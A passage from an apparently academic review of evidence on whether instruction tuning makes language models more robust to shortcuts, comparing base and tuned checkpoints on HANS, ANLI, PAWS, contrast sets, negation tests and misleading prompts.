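The same method could show whether a tuned checkpoint leads on a challenge set because it has already trained on the task. A researcher would fine-tune the base and tuned checkpoints on the same inference data, then test both on HANS. The two share their pretraining, so the comparison would not need a correction for compute. If the tuned model's lead disappeared, it probably came from familiarity with the task. If the lead remained, instruction tuning would have contributed something that ordinary task training does not.

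Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, but they compared newer models with older ones instead of making this comparison. The gap between newer and older models fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. They suggest that developers in early and mid-2023 tuned chat models mainly to please users, while later developers also aimed for high benchmark scores. If so, the effect of instruction tuning on a benchmark depends partly on when the model was tuned.

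The choice of adjustment data matters more for challenge sets than for MMLU. Fine-tuning both checkpoints on MNLI would teach them the overlap rule and could erase a real difference in robustness. Data such as WANLI, or a set in which word overlap does not predict the label, would be safer. Gupta and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they fine-tuned LLaMA 2 and Tülu 2 before their CheckList tests, but they used Quora pairs, which reward the overlap shortcut.

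The adjusted scores measure what a checkpoint can do after further training. Someone who plans to use the released model as it is needs its unadjusted score, regardless of why that score is high or low.

Unequal practice can also distort estimates of the effect of scale. Among the older base models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After 64,000 practice questions, the rise began at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. The smaller models had apparently learned more from pretraining than their original MMLU scores reflected. Comparing only base models can therefore hide a benefit of scale, as with OPT, where the benefit of a larger base model appeared on ANLI only after instruction tuning.

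### Flan-T5 on contrast sets

Flan-T5 should do well on contrast sets if training on a task is enough for robustness. Gupta and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter version on nine datasets. Eight came from Gardner and colleagues' collection, and Flan-T5's instruction data included training items for all of them. The ninth, CondaQA, was not in the instruction data and consists of questions about passages containing negation. Each prompt had an instruction and eight solved examples.

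On every dataset, Flan-T5's consistency was much lower than its performance on the original items. Gupta and colleagues present the scores as charts without exact values. On four datasets, Flan-T5 was much more consistent than the models Gardner and colleagues tested in 2020, but its consistency was high in absolute terms only on film reviews. On BoolQ and on DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting, Flan-T5 outperformed the earlier models on the original items without a similar gain in consistency.

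Gupta and colleagues added worked explanations to the examples so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), but this did not improve consistency on any dataset. Having the model generate several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer helped only on two datasets about time, MCTACO and MATRES. Both results come from a 2022 model, so they do not show how models trained extensively to reason would perform.

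The gap between accuracy on the original items and consistency can appear even when a model uses no shortcut. Consistency requires correct answers to the edited versions too, so it can never exceed accuracy on the original items. If a model is right on 90% of items, original or edited, and its errors are independent, it would be consistent on 81% of sets of two items and 59% of sets of five. If its errors clustered in the same sets, consistency could be as high as 90%.

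*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) addresses this problem with relative consistency, a measure that compares a model's consistency with how consistent other models of the same accuracy could be. The paper applies the measure to Gardner and colleagues' original results. Their models for grammatical parsing and for ROPES, a reading test, had similar consistency scores, but the parsing model had almost no chance of being more consistent than an equally accurate model, while the ROPES model was quite likely to be. Low consistency on ROPES may therefore be largely due to low accuracy. A similar analysis of Flan-T5 would show how much of its gap is more than ordinary error.

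Gupta and colleagues also tested two 13-billion-parameter models built on LLaMA 2:

- Flan-T5 did better than Tülu 2 on every dataset except PERSPECTRUM, where the model judges whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. On BoolQ and ROPES, the two had similar ordinary performance, but Tülu 2 was less consistent.
- Tülu 2 did better than Llama 2 Chat on most datasets, in both ordinary performance and consistency.

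The BoolQ and ROPES results suggest that training on a dataset can help a model answer edited items, not only ordinary ones. Flan-T5 was trained on the training splits of both datasets, and its advantage over Tülu 2 was mainly on the edited versions. However, the models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so training on these datasets may not be the cause.

Gupta and colleagues considered Tülu 2's lead over Llama 2 Chat unsurprising because Tülu 2 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. But Llama 2 Chat is also fine-tuned, so the comparison is between two kinds of tuning. Tülu 2's training data included a sample of Flan data, while Meta tuned Llama 2 Chat mainly for conversation. Tülu 2's lead would be expected if training on NLP tasks helps. The experiment included neither the base Llama 2 nor an untuned T5, so it cannot show whether instruction tuning itself made any of these models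 more consistent.

### Which gains survive

This problem does not affect the ANLI gains of FLAN and OPT-IML, because their tuning data for those tests contained no inference datasets. It also does not affect FLAN's gain on PAWS, since that model had trained on neither paraphrase nor inference data. T0's gain on ANLI is less secure because T0 was trained on PAWS and adversarial reading questions. Even the FLAN and OPT-IML gains may partly reflect practice with answer formats, which models can still get from other tasks when one task type is left out. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, training on questions from other benchmarks was enough to remove the newer models' lead on MMLU.

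When a model tuned on all of Flan 2022 beats its base version on ANLI, PAWS or adversarial question answering, the gain is weak evidence of general robustness. The model has really improved on those tasks, but a comparison that doesn't adjust for training on them cannot separate the effect of that training from a broader resistance to shortcuts.

HANS can be more informative even for these models if the instruction data contains no HANS items. Training on MNLI teaches the label scheme but supports the overlap rule, so it cannot easily explain high accuracy on the non-entailment items. A good HANS score from a model such as Flan-PaLM would therefore be stronger evidence of robustness than a good ANLI score, provided that the base model is also given solved examples and label bias does not explain the difference between the two models.

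Overlap between the instruction data and the tested tasks casts less doubt on poor results than on good ones. Training on the tested tasks should, if anything, have helped Flan-T5 on the contrast sets, so its inconsistency there is good evidence that training on a task does not by itself make a model reliable when small edits change the answer.

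## Matched base and tuned models on sets that expose heuristics

Comparing Flan-T5, Tülu 2 and Llama 2 Chat can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning because the models differ in too many other ways. Several studies from 2023 and 2024 instead compared base models with their tuned versions on HANS, ANLI, PAWS and tests of negation, and reached different conclusions. LLaMA models became slightly more robust after light instruction tuning, whereas tuned versions of PaLM and GPT-3.5 had lower balanced accuracy on HANS than their base models. Tuned models did better on most negation tests, but several of them treated almost any negated sentence as false.

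### LLaMA and Alpaca with solved examples

Weber and colleagues tested LLaMA base models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, along with an Alpaca model built from each. The Alpaca models had only supervised tuning on the Alpaca instructions, using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additions to them. These matched pairs are unusually clean because the tuning included no preference tuning and no converted NLP datasets. Any advantage Alpaca has on HANS therefore does not come from training on thousands of labelled inference pairs.

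The first experiment asked whether models pick up shortcuts from the solved examples in their prompt. It covered three tasks.

| Task | Ordinary set | Challenge sets |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | MNLI | HANS, ANLI |
| Paraphrase | Quora Question Pairs | PAWS |
| Question answering | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, AdversarialQA, SQuAD Shifts |

In SQuAD, the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage. Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the passage without changing the correct answer. People wrote the questions in AdversarialQA to make a model answer incorrectly, and SQuAD Shifts takes its passages from other kinds of text.

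Each prompt contained a few solved examples from the ordinary set, with the labels balanced. Weber and colleagues drew new examples for every test item and used several wordings from the FLAN collection, so that the result would not depend on a single prompt. For comparison, they tested RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on the same ordinary sets.

They then plotted each model's score on a challenge set against its score on the ordinary set, with both scores rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and fitted a line through the origin:

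challenge score = *β* × ordinary score.

A slope of 1 means models do equally well on both sets. A slope of 0.5 means they keep half their advantage over guessing when the shortcut stops working. Weber and colleagues fitted one line per task and type of training, so each slope covers all four sizes of LLaMA or Alpaca.

On all three tasks, the prompted models had slopes significantly closer to 1 than the fine-tuned classifiers did, although the classifiers were more accurate overall. Alpaca did slightly better than LLaMA, but the difference between them is small next to the difference between either model and the classifiers. The paper gives the slopes only in a chart. The comparison with the classifiers favours the prompted models, because ANLI's writers set out to fool RoBERTa.

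A slope below 1 can arise because the challenge items are harder, even if the model uses no shortcut. Weber and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, in which all the test items came from the challenge sets and the solved examples came from either the ordinary set or the challenge set. Most slopes for LLaMA and Alpaca moved closer to 1 but did not quite reach it. The source of the examples made little difference to these models, whereas the classifiers did much worse when trained only on the ordinary set.

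The experiment is good evidence that a handful of examples does not teach these models a shortcut, but weaker evidence that they had none already. A model that learned in pretraining to equate shared words with entailment would give the same wrong answers to HANS items whichever examples it received, so it would look robust in the second comparison.

An analysis of variance from the same experiment gives a rough comparison of size and tuning by dividing the variation in scores among the factors the researchers changed. Based on the published sums of squares, size accounts for about 20% of the variation and instruction tuning for about 3%. Both effects are statistically significant, but the effect of the kind of example is not (*p* = 0.72). (The paper also reports the type of instruction template as significant, with *p* = 0.024, but the *F* value printed beside it corresponds to a *p* of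 about 0.25.) These figures concern overall accuracy, not the slope. They also compare a ninefold increase in parameters with one light form of tuning, so they do not show that scale generally matters seven times as much.

### The same ANLI items in 1,536 setups

Weber and colleagues' second experiment tested eight models on the same ANLI items, each in 192 setups, for a total of 1,536. The setups combined two or five solved examples, balanced or random labels, examples from ANLI or from the Quora paraphrase data, matching or mixed wordings, and several other choices. Accuracy for the larger models ranged from below chance to 67% depending on the setup, so a test with a single prompt could make a 65-billion-parameter model appear no better than guessing at ANLI or better than some classifiers trained for it.

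To find the main effect of each choice, Weber and colleagues regressed accuracy on that choice across all combinations of the others, separately at each model size:

accuracy = *β*₁*λ* + *β*₀,

where *λ* is 1 when the choice is present and 0 when it is absent. The coefficient *β*₁ is then the average change in accuracy that comes with it.

Instruction tuning raised accuracy at all four sizes, but the quality of the instruction had the largest effect. One of the better templates gave the options for judging a claim as "true, false, or inconclusive", and one of the worse gave them as "guaranteed, possible, or impossible". Part of this effect is expected from the design, because Weber and colleagues first tried 15 templates on the same models and chose the two best and two worst.

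More examples and balanced labels helped slightly, but not significantly. Calibration, which adjusts the label probabilities based on the model's answers to a prompt without content, lowered accuracy for every model size except the smallest. Showing examples with only one label, or from the wrong task, harmed the larger models most. Many of these effects changed with the template, so advice such as "calibrate the model first" may not hold across different wordings of the task.

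Accuracy alone does not show all of the instability. Among the 15 templates, Weber and colleagues found two groups that were similarly accurate but led the models to make very different predictions. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well a model's predictions agreed between two setups, counting only items it answered correctly in at least one of them. Repeating the same mistakes therefore could not raise a model's score.

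Consistency, measured by kappa, was higher for Alpaca than for LLaMA. In *The ICL Consistency Test*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) turned part of the experiment into a benchmark of 96 setups and tested the same eight models. Averaged over all setup choices, consistency rose with size among the Alpaca models but not among the LLaMA models. No kappa value exceeded 0.75, so even the best model changed some of its answers when only the setup changed. This resembles the pattern for OPT on ANLI, where the larger model had an advantage only after tuning.

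These results favour tuning on both kinds of robustness, but the gain in input robustness is slight. They also do not show how accuracy divides between the two labels, which matters on HANS.

### HANS scored by label

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, reported that division for ten models, including two families with both a base and a tuned version. Their prompt contained eight solved pairs from MNLI, followed by a HANS premise and a yes-or-no question of the form "Is it definitely true that the lawyer advised the actor?" Each model was tested on 600 items, 100 for each combination of heuristic and label.

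The table shows results without chain-of-thought prompting. Mueller and colleagues published the two accuracies. The other columns are calculated from their data, with half an item added to each cell for *d′* and *c*.

| Model | Training | Entailment | Non-entailment | Balanced accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Base | 98% | 60% | 79.0% | 2.22 | −0.85 |
| Flan-PaLM | Instruction tuning | 100% | 39% | 69.5% | 2.30 | −1.43 |
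| code-davinci-002 | Base | 92% | 81% | 86.5% | 2.27 | −0.26 |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 72% | 91% | 81.5% | 1.88 | +0.37 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 97% | 70% | 83.5% | 2.43 | −0.69 |

Balanced accuracy fell after instruction tuning in both families, by 9.5 points for PaLM and 5 points for GPT-3.5, but the label bias moved in opposite directions. Flan-PaLM answered "yes" more often than PaLM, so it gained on entailment items and lost 21 points on non-entailment items. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 answered "no" more often than its base version, so it gained 10 points on non-entailment items and lost 20 on entailment items. A researcher who looked only at items where the heuristic fails would conclude that tuning made PaLM less robust and GPT-3.5 more robust. In text-davinci-003, the bias moved back towards "yes".

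Discrimination (*d′*) was 2.27 for code-davinci-002 and 1.88 for text-davinci-002. The drop is about twice its standard error, which is some evidence that the tuned model separated the two labels less well. Text-davinci-003 had a higher *d′* than the base model, but the difference is within the range of chance variation.

The *d′* for Flan-PaLM is unreliable because it depends on how one corrects a score near 100%. The scores for the separate heuristics imply that the model actually got 299 of the 300 entailment items right, which gives a *d′* of 2.43 without correction and 2.30 with half an item added to each cell. One more correct answer would raise the corrected figure to 2.66. PaLM's 2.22 is too close to these values to say that tuning improved discrimination.

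Breaking the non-entailment scores down by heuristic gives a less favourable picture of Flan-PaLM.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 97% | 57% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM | 78% | 36% | 3% |
| code-davinci-002 | 99% | 70% | 74% |
| text-davinci-002 | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| text-davinci-003 | 99% | 50% | 61% |

On constituent items, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "The artist slept", Flan-PaLM answered "yes" to all 100 entailments and 97 of the 100 non-entailments. Its *d′* is lower than PaLM's for all three heuristics: 2.9 against 3.3 for lexical overlap, 2.2 against 2.3 for subsequence, and 0.8 against 2.0 for constituent. The subsequence and constituent comparisons again depend heavily on the correction because the entailment scores are nearly perfect. Still, these data provide little evidence that instruction tuning helped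 PaLM resist the heuristics.

Flan-PaLM's tuning data includes MNLI, so its poor score fits the hypothesis that such data can teach a model the overlap rule. The score also fits a general tendency to answer "yes", and the two explanations cannot be distinguished using HANS alone. One pair of models would be weak evidence for either.

With 300 items per label, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about six points, and the true margin is probably wider because HANS generates its items from so few templates. PaLM's 21-point loss is well outside that margin, but the smaller changes between the GPT-3.5 models are less certain.

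The history of the GPT-3.5 models is also uncertain. Mueller and colleagues list code-davinci-002 as having no additional training and text-davinci-002 as tuned on instructions and human-labelled examples, but they relied on estimates and on an OpenAI page that the company later took down. OpenAI has not published the tuning data. Despite its name, text-davinci-003 is not necessarily a simple continuation of text-davinci-002, so the three rows cannot be treated as a clean sequence of training stages.

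### Reasoning prompts and other syntactic shortcuts

Much of the difference in label bias disappeared when Mueller and colleagues changed the prompt. They added a short grammatical analysis to each solved example, naming the subjects and verbs of the two sentences, and the models wrote a similar analysis before answering. Both code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 then scored 97% on entailment items, and they scored 59% and 57% on non-entailment items. Without the analysis, the two models had differed by 20 points on entailment and 10 on non-entailment. The tuned model's tendency to answer "no" was therefore specific to the shorter prompt.

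The analyses mostly worsened performance on HANS. PaLM fell from 60% to 55% on non-entailment items, and text-davinci-003 fell from 70% to 48%. Flan-PaLM improved, but only from 39% to 46%. These models date from 2022, before developers trained models extensively to reason, so the results are weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would perform.

Mueller and colleagues also used two tasks in which the model rewrites a sentence. To turn "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks" into a question, the model should move "haven't" to the front, but a model following word order would move "have" because it comes first. Both rules gave the right answer in the solved examples, so only the test items showed which one the model had adopted. In the other task, the model changes past-tense verbs to the present, and the shortcut is to make a verb agree with the nearest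 noun instead of its subject.

The base model code-davinci-002 did best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on items where the two rules give different answers. On these items, text-davinci-003 did consistently worse than text-davinci-002, but it did at least as well on items where both rules work. Mueller and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have harmed generalisation, but they call this preliminary. They had no pair of models that differed only in that training.

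Scale does not explain their results well. On HANS, the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 had a balanced accuracy of 81%, slightly above that of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters but was pretrained on less than half as many tokens. Models that had seen more computer code in pretraining tended to do better on the rewriting tasks, but not on HANS.

### Why the LLaMA and PaLM results disagree

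The models differ most obviously in their tuning data. Alpaca was tuned on general requests, Flan-PaLM on a very large set of converted NLP datasets, and text-davinci-002 on data that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. Light tuning on general requests may make a model better at following the prompt while leaving how it judges sentence pairs mostly unchanged. Training on MNLI could change both how the model judges the pairs and how readily it answers "entailment".

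The two studies also used different prompts. Weber and colleagues averaged over several templates, drew new solved examples for each item, and restricted the answer to the allowed labels. Mueller and colleagues used one form of question and had the models write their answers. The phrase "definitely true" sets a strict standard, which some models may apply more literally than others. A shift in label bias under one question could also disappear under another, as it did when the models wrote out an analysis. Averaging over templates would partly hide such shifts.

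Most importantly, the two studies measured different things. The slope combines results from HANS and ANLI across all four model sizes, without separating them by label. It also treats robustness as a ratio. Suppose a base model scores 30 points above chance on MNLI and 15 above chance on a challenge set, and its tuned version scores 50 and 28. The slope rises from 0.50 to 0.56, which counts as greater robustness, even though the gap between the two sets grows from 15 to 22 points. Alpaca's advantage could come from a pattern like this or from actually using shortcuts less.

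The findings are compatible because instruction tuning can make a family of models better at inference across many prompts and still leave a particular model more likely to answer "yes" to HANS items. Publishing the LLaMA and Alpaca scores on HANS by label would show whether their small gain in robustness remains after correcting for label bias. Tuning LLaMA on Flan data and repeating both tests would help separate the effect of the tuning data from the effect of the measure.

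### Llama 3 before and after post-training

Meta's comparison is closer in design to Weber and colleagues'. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares scores on ordinary and adversarial benchmarks for Llama 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with one chart for the base models and one for the post-trained ones. It pairs Quora questions with PAWS, SQuAD with Adversarial SQuAD and Dynabench SQuAD, and a set of school mathematics problems with an altered version.

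The word scrambling in PAWS had little apparent effect even on the base models, so instruction tuning had no gap to close. Meta's researchers present this result as confirming what Weber and colleagues found. By contrast, FLAN's base model scored below the majority-class rate on PAWS in 2021. Much of the improvement on this heuristic between the two generations must therefore have come from more or better pretraining, before instruction tuning.

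In question answering, where a gap did remain, the pattern was similar for base and post-trained versions. Neither scaling to 405 billion parameters nor post-training removed the effect of a misleading sentence in the passage.

The paper presents these scores only in charts, so a difference of a few points between a base model and its tuned version could go unnoticed. Llama 3's post-training also combined supervised tuning with preference tuning, so even a clear difference would not show the effect of instruction tuning alone.

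### Negation as a shortcut

Tuned models gained the most on negation, which also gave the clearest example of a shortcut that base models did not show. In ordinary inference data, a negation in the hypothesis suggests contradiction. A challenge set can break that link by adding "not" to a pair so that the correct label is something other than contradiction, or by testing whether a model notices the negation at all.

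Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, compared two 175-billion-parameter OpenAI models on six classification sets. They call text-davinci-001 the base model and text-davinci-003 its instruction-tuned variant. But Mueller and colleagues list text-davinci-001 as already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, so the study compares an earlier and a later tuned model, not a matched base and tuned pair. The last column is for prompts with a hint about negation, which for inference tasks states that the question requires reasoning about negation.

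| Test | Chance | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or antonym | 50% | 50.1% | 68.7% | 78.0% |
| SNLI with added negation | 33% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| MNLI with added negation | 33% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| RTE with added negation | 50% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| NaN-NLI | 33% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| MoNLI | 50% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

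The later model gained 18 to 37 points on the first five sets. NaN-NLI contains negations that apply to only part of a sentence, as in "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had." Truong and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have trained the later model on similar data, which would explain some of the gains.

MoNLI is the exception. It tests whether a model can handle the way negation reverses some entailments. Owning a dog entails owning a mammal, but not owning a dog does not entail not owning a mammal. The later model scored below chance, and the hint lowered its score further. Truong and colleagues suspect that it had learned the relation between "dog" and "mammal" and applied it while ignoring the negation. If so, learning word meanings better would lead to more errors on these items.

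Increasing model size alone helped little in their experiments. GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters scored around or below chance on most of the inference sets. Larger models were more likely to complete a sentence such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" with a word that makes it false, like "medicine". The tuned text-davinci-003 made this error slightly more often than text-davinci-001.

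Truong and colleagues also report that Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, did better than text-davinci-001 on most of the inference sets, but their results show it ahead on only two of the five, SNLI and RTE with added negation. Flan-T5 also had the benefit of the hint, and its tuning data includes SNLI. The comparison is therefore poor evidence for their conclusion that instruction tuning matters much more than size.

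True matched pairs appear in work by García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*. They generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and asked models whether each was true or false. Most sentences belong to sets of this form:

| | True relation | Relation with a random word |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | "Bills are commonly part of birds" (true) | "Bills are commonly part of human bodies" (false) |
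| Negated | "Bills are never part of birds" (false) | "Bills are never part of human bodies" (true) |

A model must combine its knowledge of birds with the meaning of "never" to get all four right. A model that always answers "true" or always answers "false" gets exactly two right, so the design also reveals simple rules like these.

The base models mostly answered "true" regardless of the sentence. T5 accepted 96.6% of affirmative sentences about true relations but rejected only 0.4% of those with a random word. Flan-T5 accepted 86.1% of the first group and rejected 94.6% of the second. However, it nearly always answered "false" to negated sentences, so it was right 96.1% of the time when the relation was true and 6.2% of the time when it was not.

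The next table averages the two published accuracies in each row of the design, which gives an approximate balanced accuracy. About 5% of the sentences concern antonyms and follow a different label pattern.

| Base model | Tuned model | Affirmative, before and after | Negated, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | Flan-T5-XXL | 49% → 90% | 51% → 51% |
| LLaMA 13B | Vicuna 13B | 48% → 81% | 51% → 44% |
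| LLaMA 30B | WizardLM 30B | 57% → 71% | 49% → 49% |
| Falcon 40B | Falcon 40B Instruct | 51% → 68% | 49% → 47% |
| Pythia 12B | Dolly 12B | 49% → 53% | 51% → 49% |

In every pair, tuning improved performance on affirmative sentences but not on negated ones. The tuned models could use information they already had about birds and bodies, but they handled "never" by a rule that gives the right answer only half the time. García-Ferrero and colleagues confirmed this with antonyms. Flan-T5 rejected over 98% of negated sentences about synonyms, which are false, but accepted only 22% to 26% of those about antonyms, which are true.

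This affects how to read their coherence measure, which counts an answer as coherent if adding a negation reverses it. Flan-T5 was fully coherent on 46.4% of the sets of sentences about true relations, while T5 scored zero. Answering "true" to affirmative sentences and "false" to negated ones is enough to produce this gain, without a better understanding of negation, and on sentences with a random word, Flan-T5's coherence was only 1.2%.

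The base models were given no solved examples, so they may have always answered "true" because they did not grasp the task, as with the zero-shot results on HANS. Some of the tuned models also received their own chat formatting and an extra instruction to answer only "True" or "False". The large gains on affirmative sentences could shrink if both checkpoints were given examples. Confusion about the task is a weaker explanation for the tuned models' failure on negated sentences, since they clearly understood the same question about affirmative ones.

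More parameters did not help the base models under these conditions, and overall accuracy stayed between 50% and 52.4% across LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The tuning data did matter, and two tuned versions of one base model can have quite different label biases. Vicuna and Koala both start from LLaMA 13B and both were tuned on conversations, but Koala answered "false" to nearly everything and was right about only 20.4% of affirmative sentences with a true relation, compared with Vicuna's 83.1%.

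Training on the benchmark itself raised Vicuna's accuracy to 95.7%, but training on only part of it did not generalize well. When García-Ferrero and colleagues trained the model on one of their eleven sentence patterns at a time, it failed on some of the others, especially where antonyms reverse the usual labels. When they trained it on affirmative sentences alone, it learned to ignore negation instead of treating it as a sign of falsehood, and its accuracy on most kinds of negated sentence was only about 6%.

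### Evidence from newer models

All the matched pairs above are at least two years old. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison of base and tuned Qwen, OLMo or Gemma checkpoints on HANS, ANLI or PAWS. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses all three sets, but it studies models fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI.

*LANTERN* (2026) is more relevant, although it tests altered questions and answer options instead of these sets. It reports that instruct models were more accurate than their base counterparts and more robust to the changes, while base models, especially in the LLaMA family, varied widely. It also notes that Phi-4 performed poorly despite having 14 billion parameters. These results agree with Alpaca's slight advantage over LLaMA. However, some tests used open-ended generation, where a base model can lose points for not answering in the expected form.

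Negation remains difficult for some newer models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy differed dramatically between negation written as a prefix, such as "un-", and the same negation written as "not". The paper also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation and every time when it contained a compound one. Repeating the four-sentence test on current base and tuned checkpoints, with solved examples for both, would show whether tuning still teaches models to treat "never" as a sign that a sentence is false.

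## How tuned models respond to unfamiliar, misleading and superfluous instructions

The tuned models that answered "false" to almost any sentence containing "never" were applying a surface rule to the test items. A model could also apply a surface rule to its instructions, by recognising a template from training and doing the task that usually went with it. To check for this, researchers can reword the request or ask a different question. A model that follows the meaning of an instruction should change its answers only when the question changes.

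### Prompts that ask the wrong question

Webson and Pavlick tried the second approach on RTE, the ordinary inference set, using two labels. The model always answers "yes" or "no". They wrote five kinds of prompt, all before seeing any results.

| Kind of prompt | Example of the text added to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
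| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." |
| Empty | None |

They fine-tuned T5 and T0 models on 16 labelled items formatted with the prompt being tested. GPT-3 instead received up to 16 solved examples in its prompt. They compared the kinds of prompt using a t-test and a rank-based test, corrected for the number of comparisons. The table shows median accuracy.

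| Model | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion (base) | 65.3% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | Below 50% |
| T5, 11 billion (base) | 66.8% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 64.3% | 55.6% |
| T0, 11 billion (tuned T5) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 74.0% | 79.1% | 69.9% |
| T0++, 11 billion (tuned T5) | 83.2% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 82.7% | 75.1% |

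T0, the instruction-tuned version of T5, was more accurate than T5 with every kind of prompt, and tuning cut the interquartile range of accuracy with instructive prompts from 14.6 points to 6.2. But T5 did about 7 points worse when the prompt asked about paraphrase or shared words instead of entailment, while T0 did equally well with both. Webson and Pavlick call T0 "somewhat too robust" for this reason. Size alone did not make a base model more sensitive to meaning, since GPT-3 showed no significant difference between instructive prompts and any other kind except empty ones.

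The 16 labelled items weaken this evidence, because anyone who sees "Is this a sports news?" followed by 16 answers that track entailment might reasonably conclude that the question is a mistake. The zero-shot results avoid this problem, but they are informative only for the tuned models, because T5 and GPT-3 were barely above chance without examples. The next table shows averages of the accuracies that Webson and Pavlick list for individual prompts.

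| Model, no examples | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion | 65.7% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 60.5% |
| T0, 11 billion | 75.7% | 71.0% | 61.4% | 63.1% |
| T0++, 11 billion | 82.4% | 73.1% | 63.5% | 57.7% |

The smallest model performed almost the same whether it was given the right question or a wrong one. The difference was clearer for the larger T0, and T0++, which was trained on more datasets, performed significantly better with instructive prompts than with any other kind. Sensitivity to a prompt's meaning therefore increased with both model size and the amount of instruction data.

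That sensitivity varied by prompt. T0++ scored 78% when asked "Is this grammatically correct?", about the same as when asked whether the hypothesis was justified. All RTE sentences are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would always say "yes" and score 52.7%. But T0++ scored 48.4% when asked "Is this French?", close to the 47.3% it would get by always saying "no", so it may have answered the French question and ignored the grammar one.

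T0 also seems to respond to the layout of a prompt. In the irrelevant prompts, the hypothesis appears in quotation marks followed by a question mark, as in an ordinary question about a passage. Removing these marks substantially lowered the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter T0 but made no significant difference to T5 of the same size. The answer words mattered even more. T0 learned much faster from a misleading prompt answered "yes" or "no" than from a proper one answered "cat" or "dog".

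On ANLI, a challenge set, the 3-billion-parameter T0 also did almost as well with irrelevant prompts as with instructive ones. After fine-tuning on 256 items from ANLI's first round, its median accuracy was 46.5% with irrelevant prompts and 47.9% with instructive ones. In a preliminary test, Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT, a small model without instruction tuning, on a few RTE items and then tested it on HANS. Misleading prompts made it perform worse, especially on non-entailment items with high word overlap. A prompt's wording may therefore affect whether a model learns a heuristic.

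### When too little variation is a fault

The spread of accuracy that T0's developers measured cannot distinguish prompt robustness from indifference to the question asked. To tell the two apart, a tester needs prompts that ask different questions about the same items. Let *ŷ*ₚ and *ŷ*_q be the model's answers under prompts *p* and *q*, and *y*ₚ and *y*_q the correct answers to what each prompt asks. One simple measure is

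excess agreement = Pr(*ŷ*ₚ = *ŷ*_q) − Pr(*y*ₚ = *y*_q).

When *p* and *q* are paraphrases, the second term is 1 and the result should be 0. When they ask different questions, a clearly positive result means the model gives the same answer more often than it should.

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) paired each misleading prompt with items on which the question it asks and the entailment question have opposite answers. A high score on the entailment question therefore means that the model did not do what the prompt said. They gave the same items to four tuned models and to online crowd workers, each of whom saw one test item before any others.

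People followed the misleading prompts. When one prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, they answered that question and scored 0% on inference. On the same prompt, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on inference, while Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. These figures are coarse because each misleading prompt had only five items. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though its behavior varied widely from prompt to prompt.

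When the prompt was an irrelevant remark about Middle English inflections, people still scored 79% on inference, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5 and 75% for GPT-4. Judging whether one sentence follows from another seems to be a natural default when no task is specified. Webson and colleagues therefore withdraw the earlier criticism that models do too well with irrelevant prompts, but keep it for misleading ones. They tested no base models, and OpenAI has disclosed little about GPT-4's training, so it is unclear whether scale, better data or preference tuning made it follow the prompts more faithfully.

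### What a model learns from the instructions in its training data

If tuned models rely on something other than the meaning of instructions, removing most of that meaning from the training data should do little harm. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by training a 770-million-parameter T5 on two versions of data from Super-NaturalInstructions. One version had the original task definitions. The other listed only the allowed labels for classification tasks and gave no definition for other tasks. The two models scored almost the same on held-out tasks.

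Much of the early benefit of tuning came from learning the answer format. On classification tasks, training on one item per task raised the share of answers that were valid labels from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as guessing at random among the valid labels (42.6%). With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

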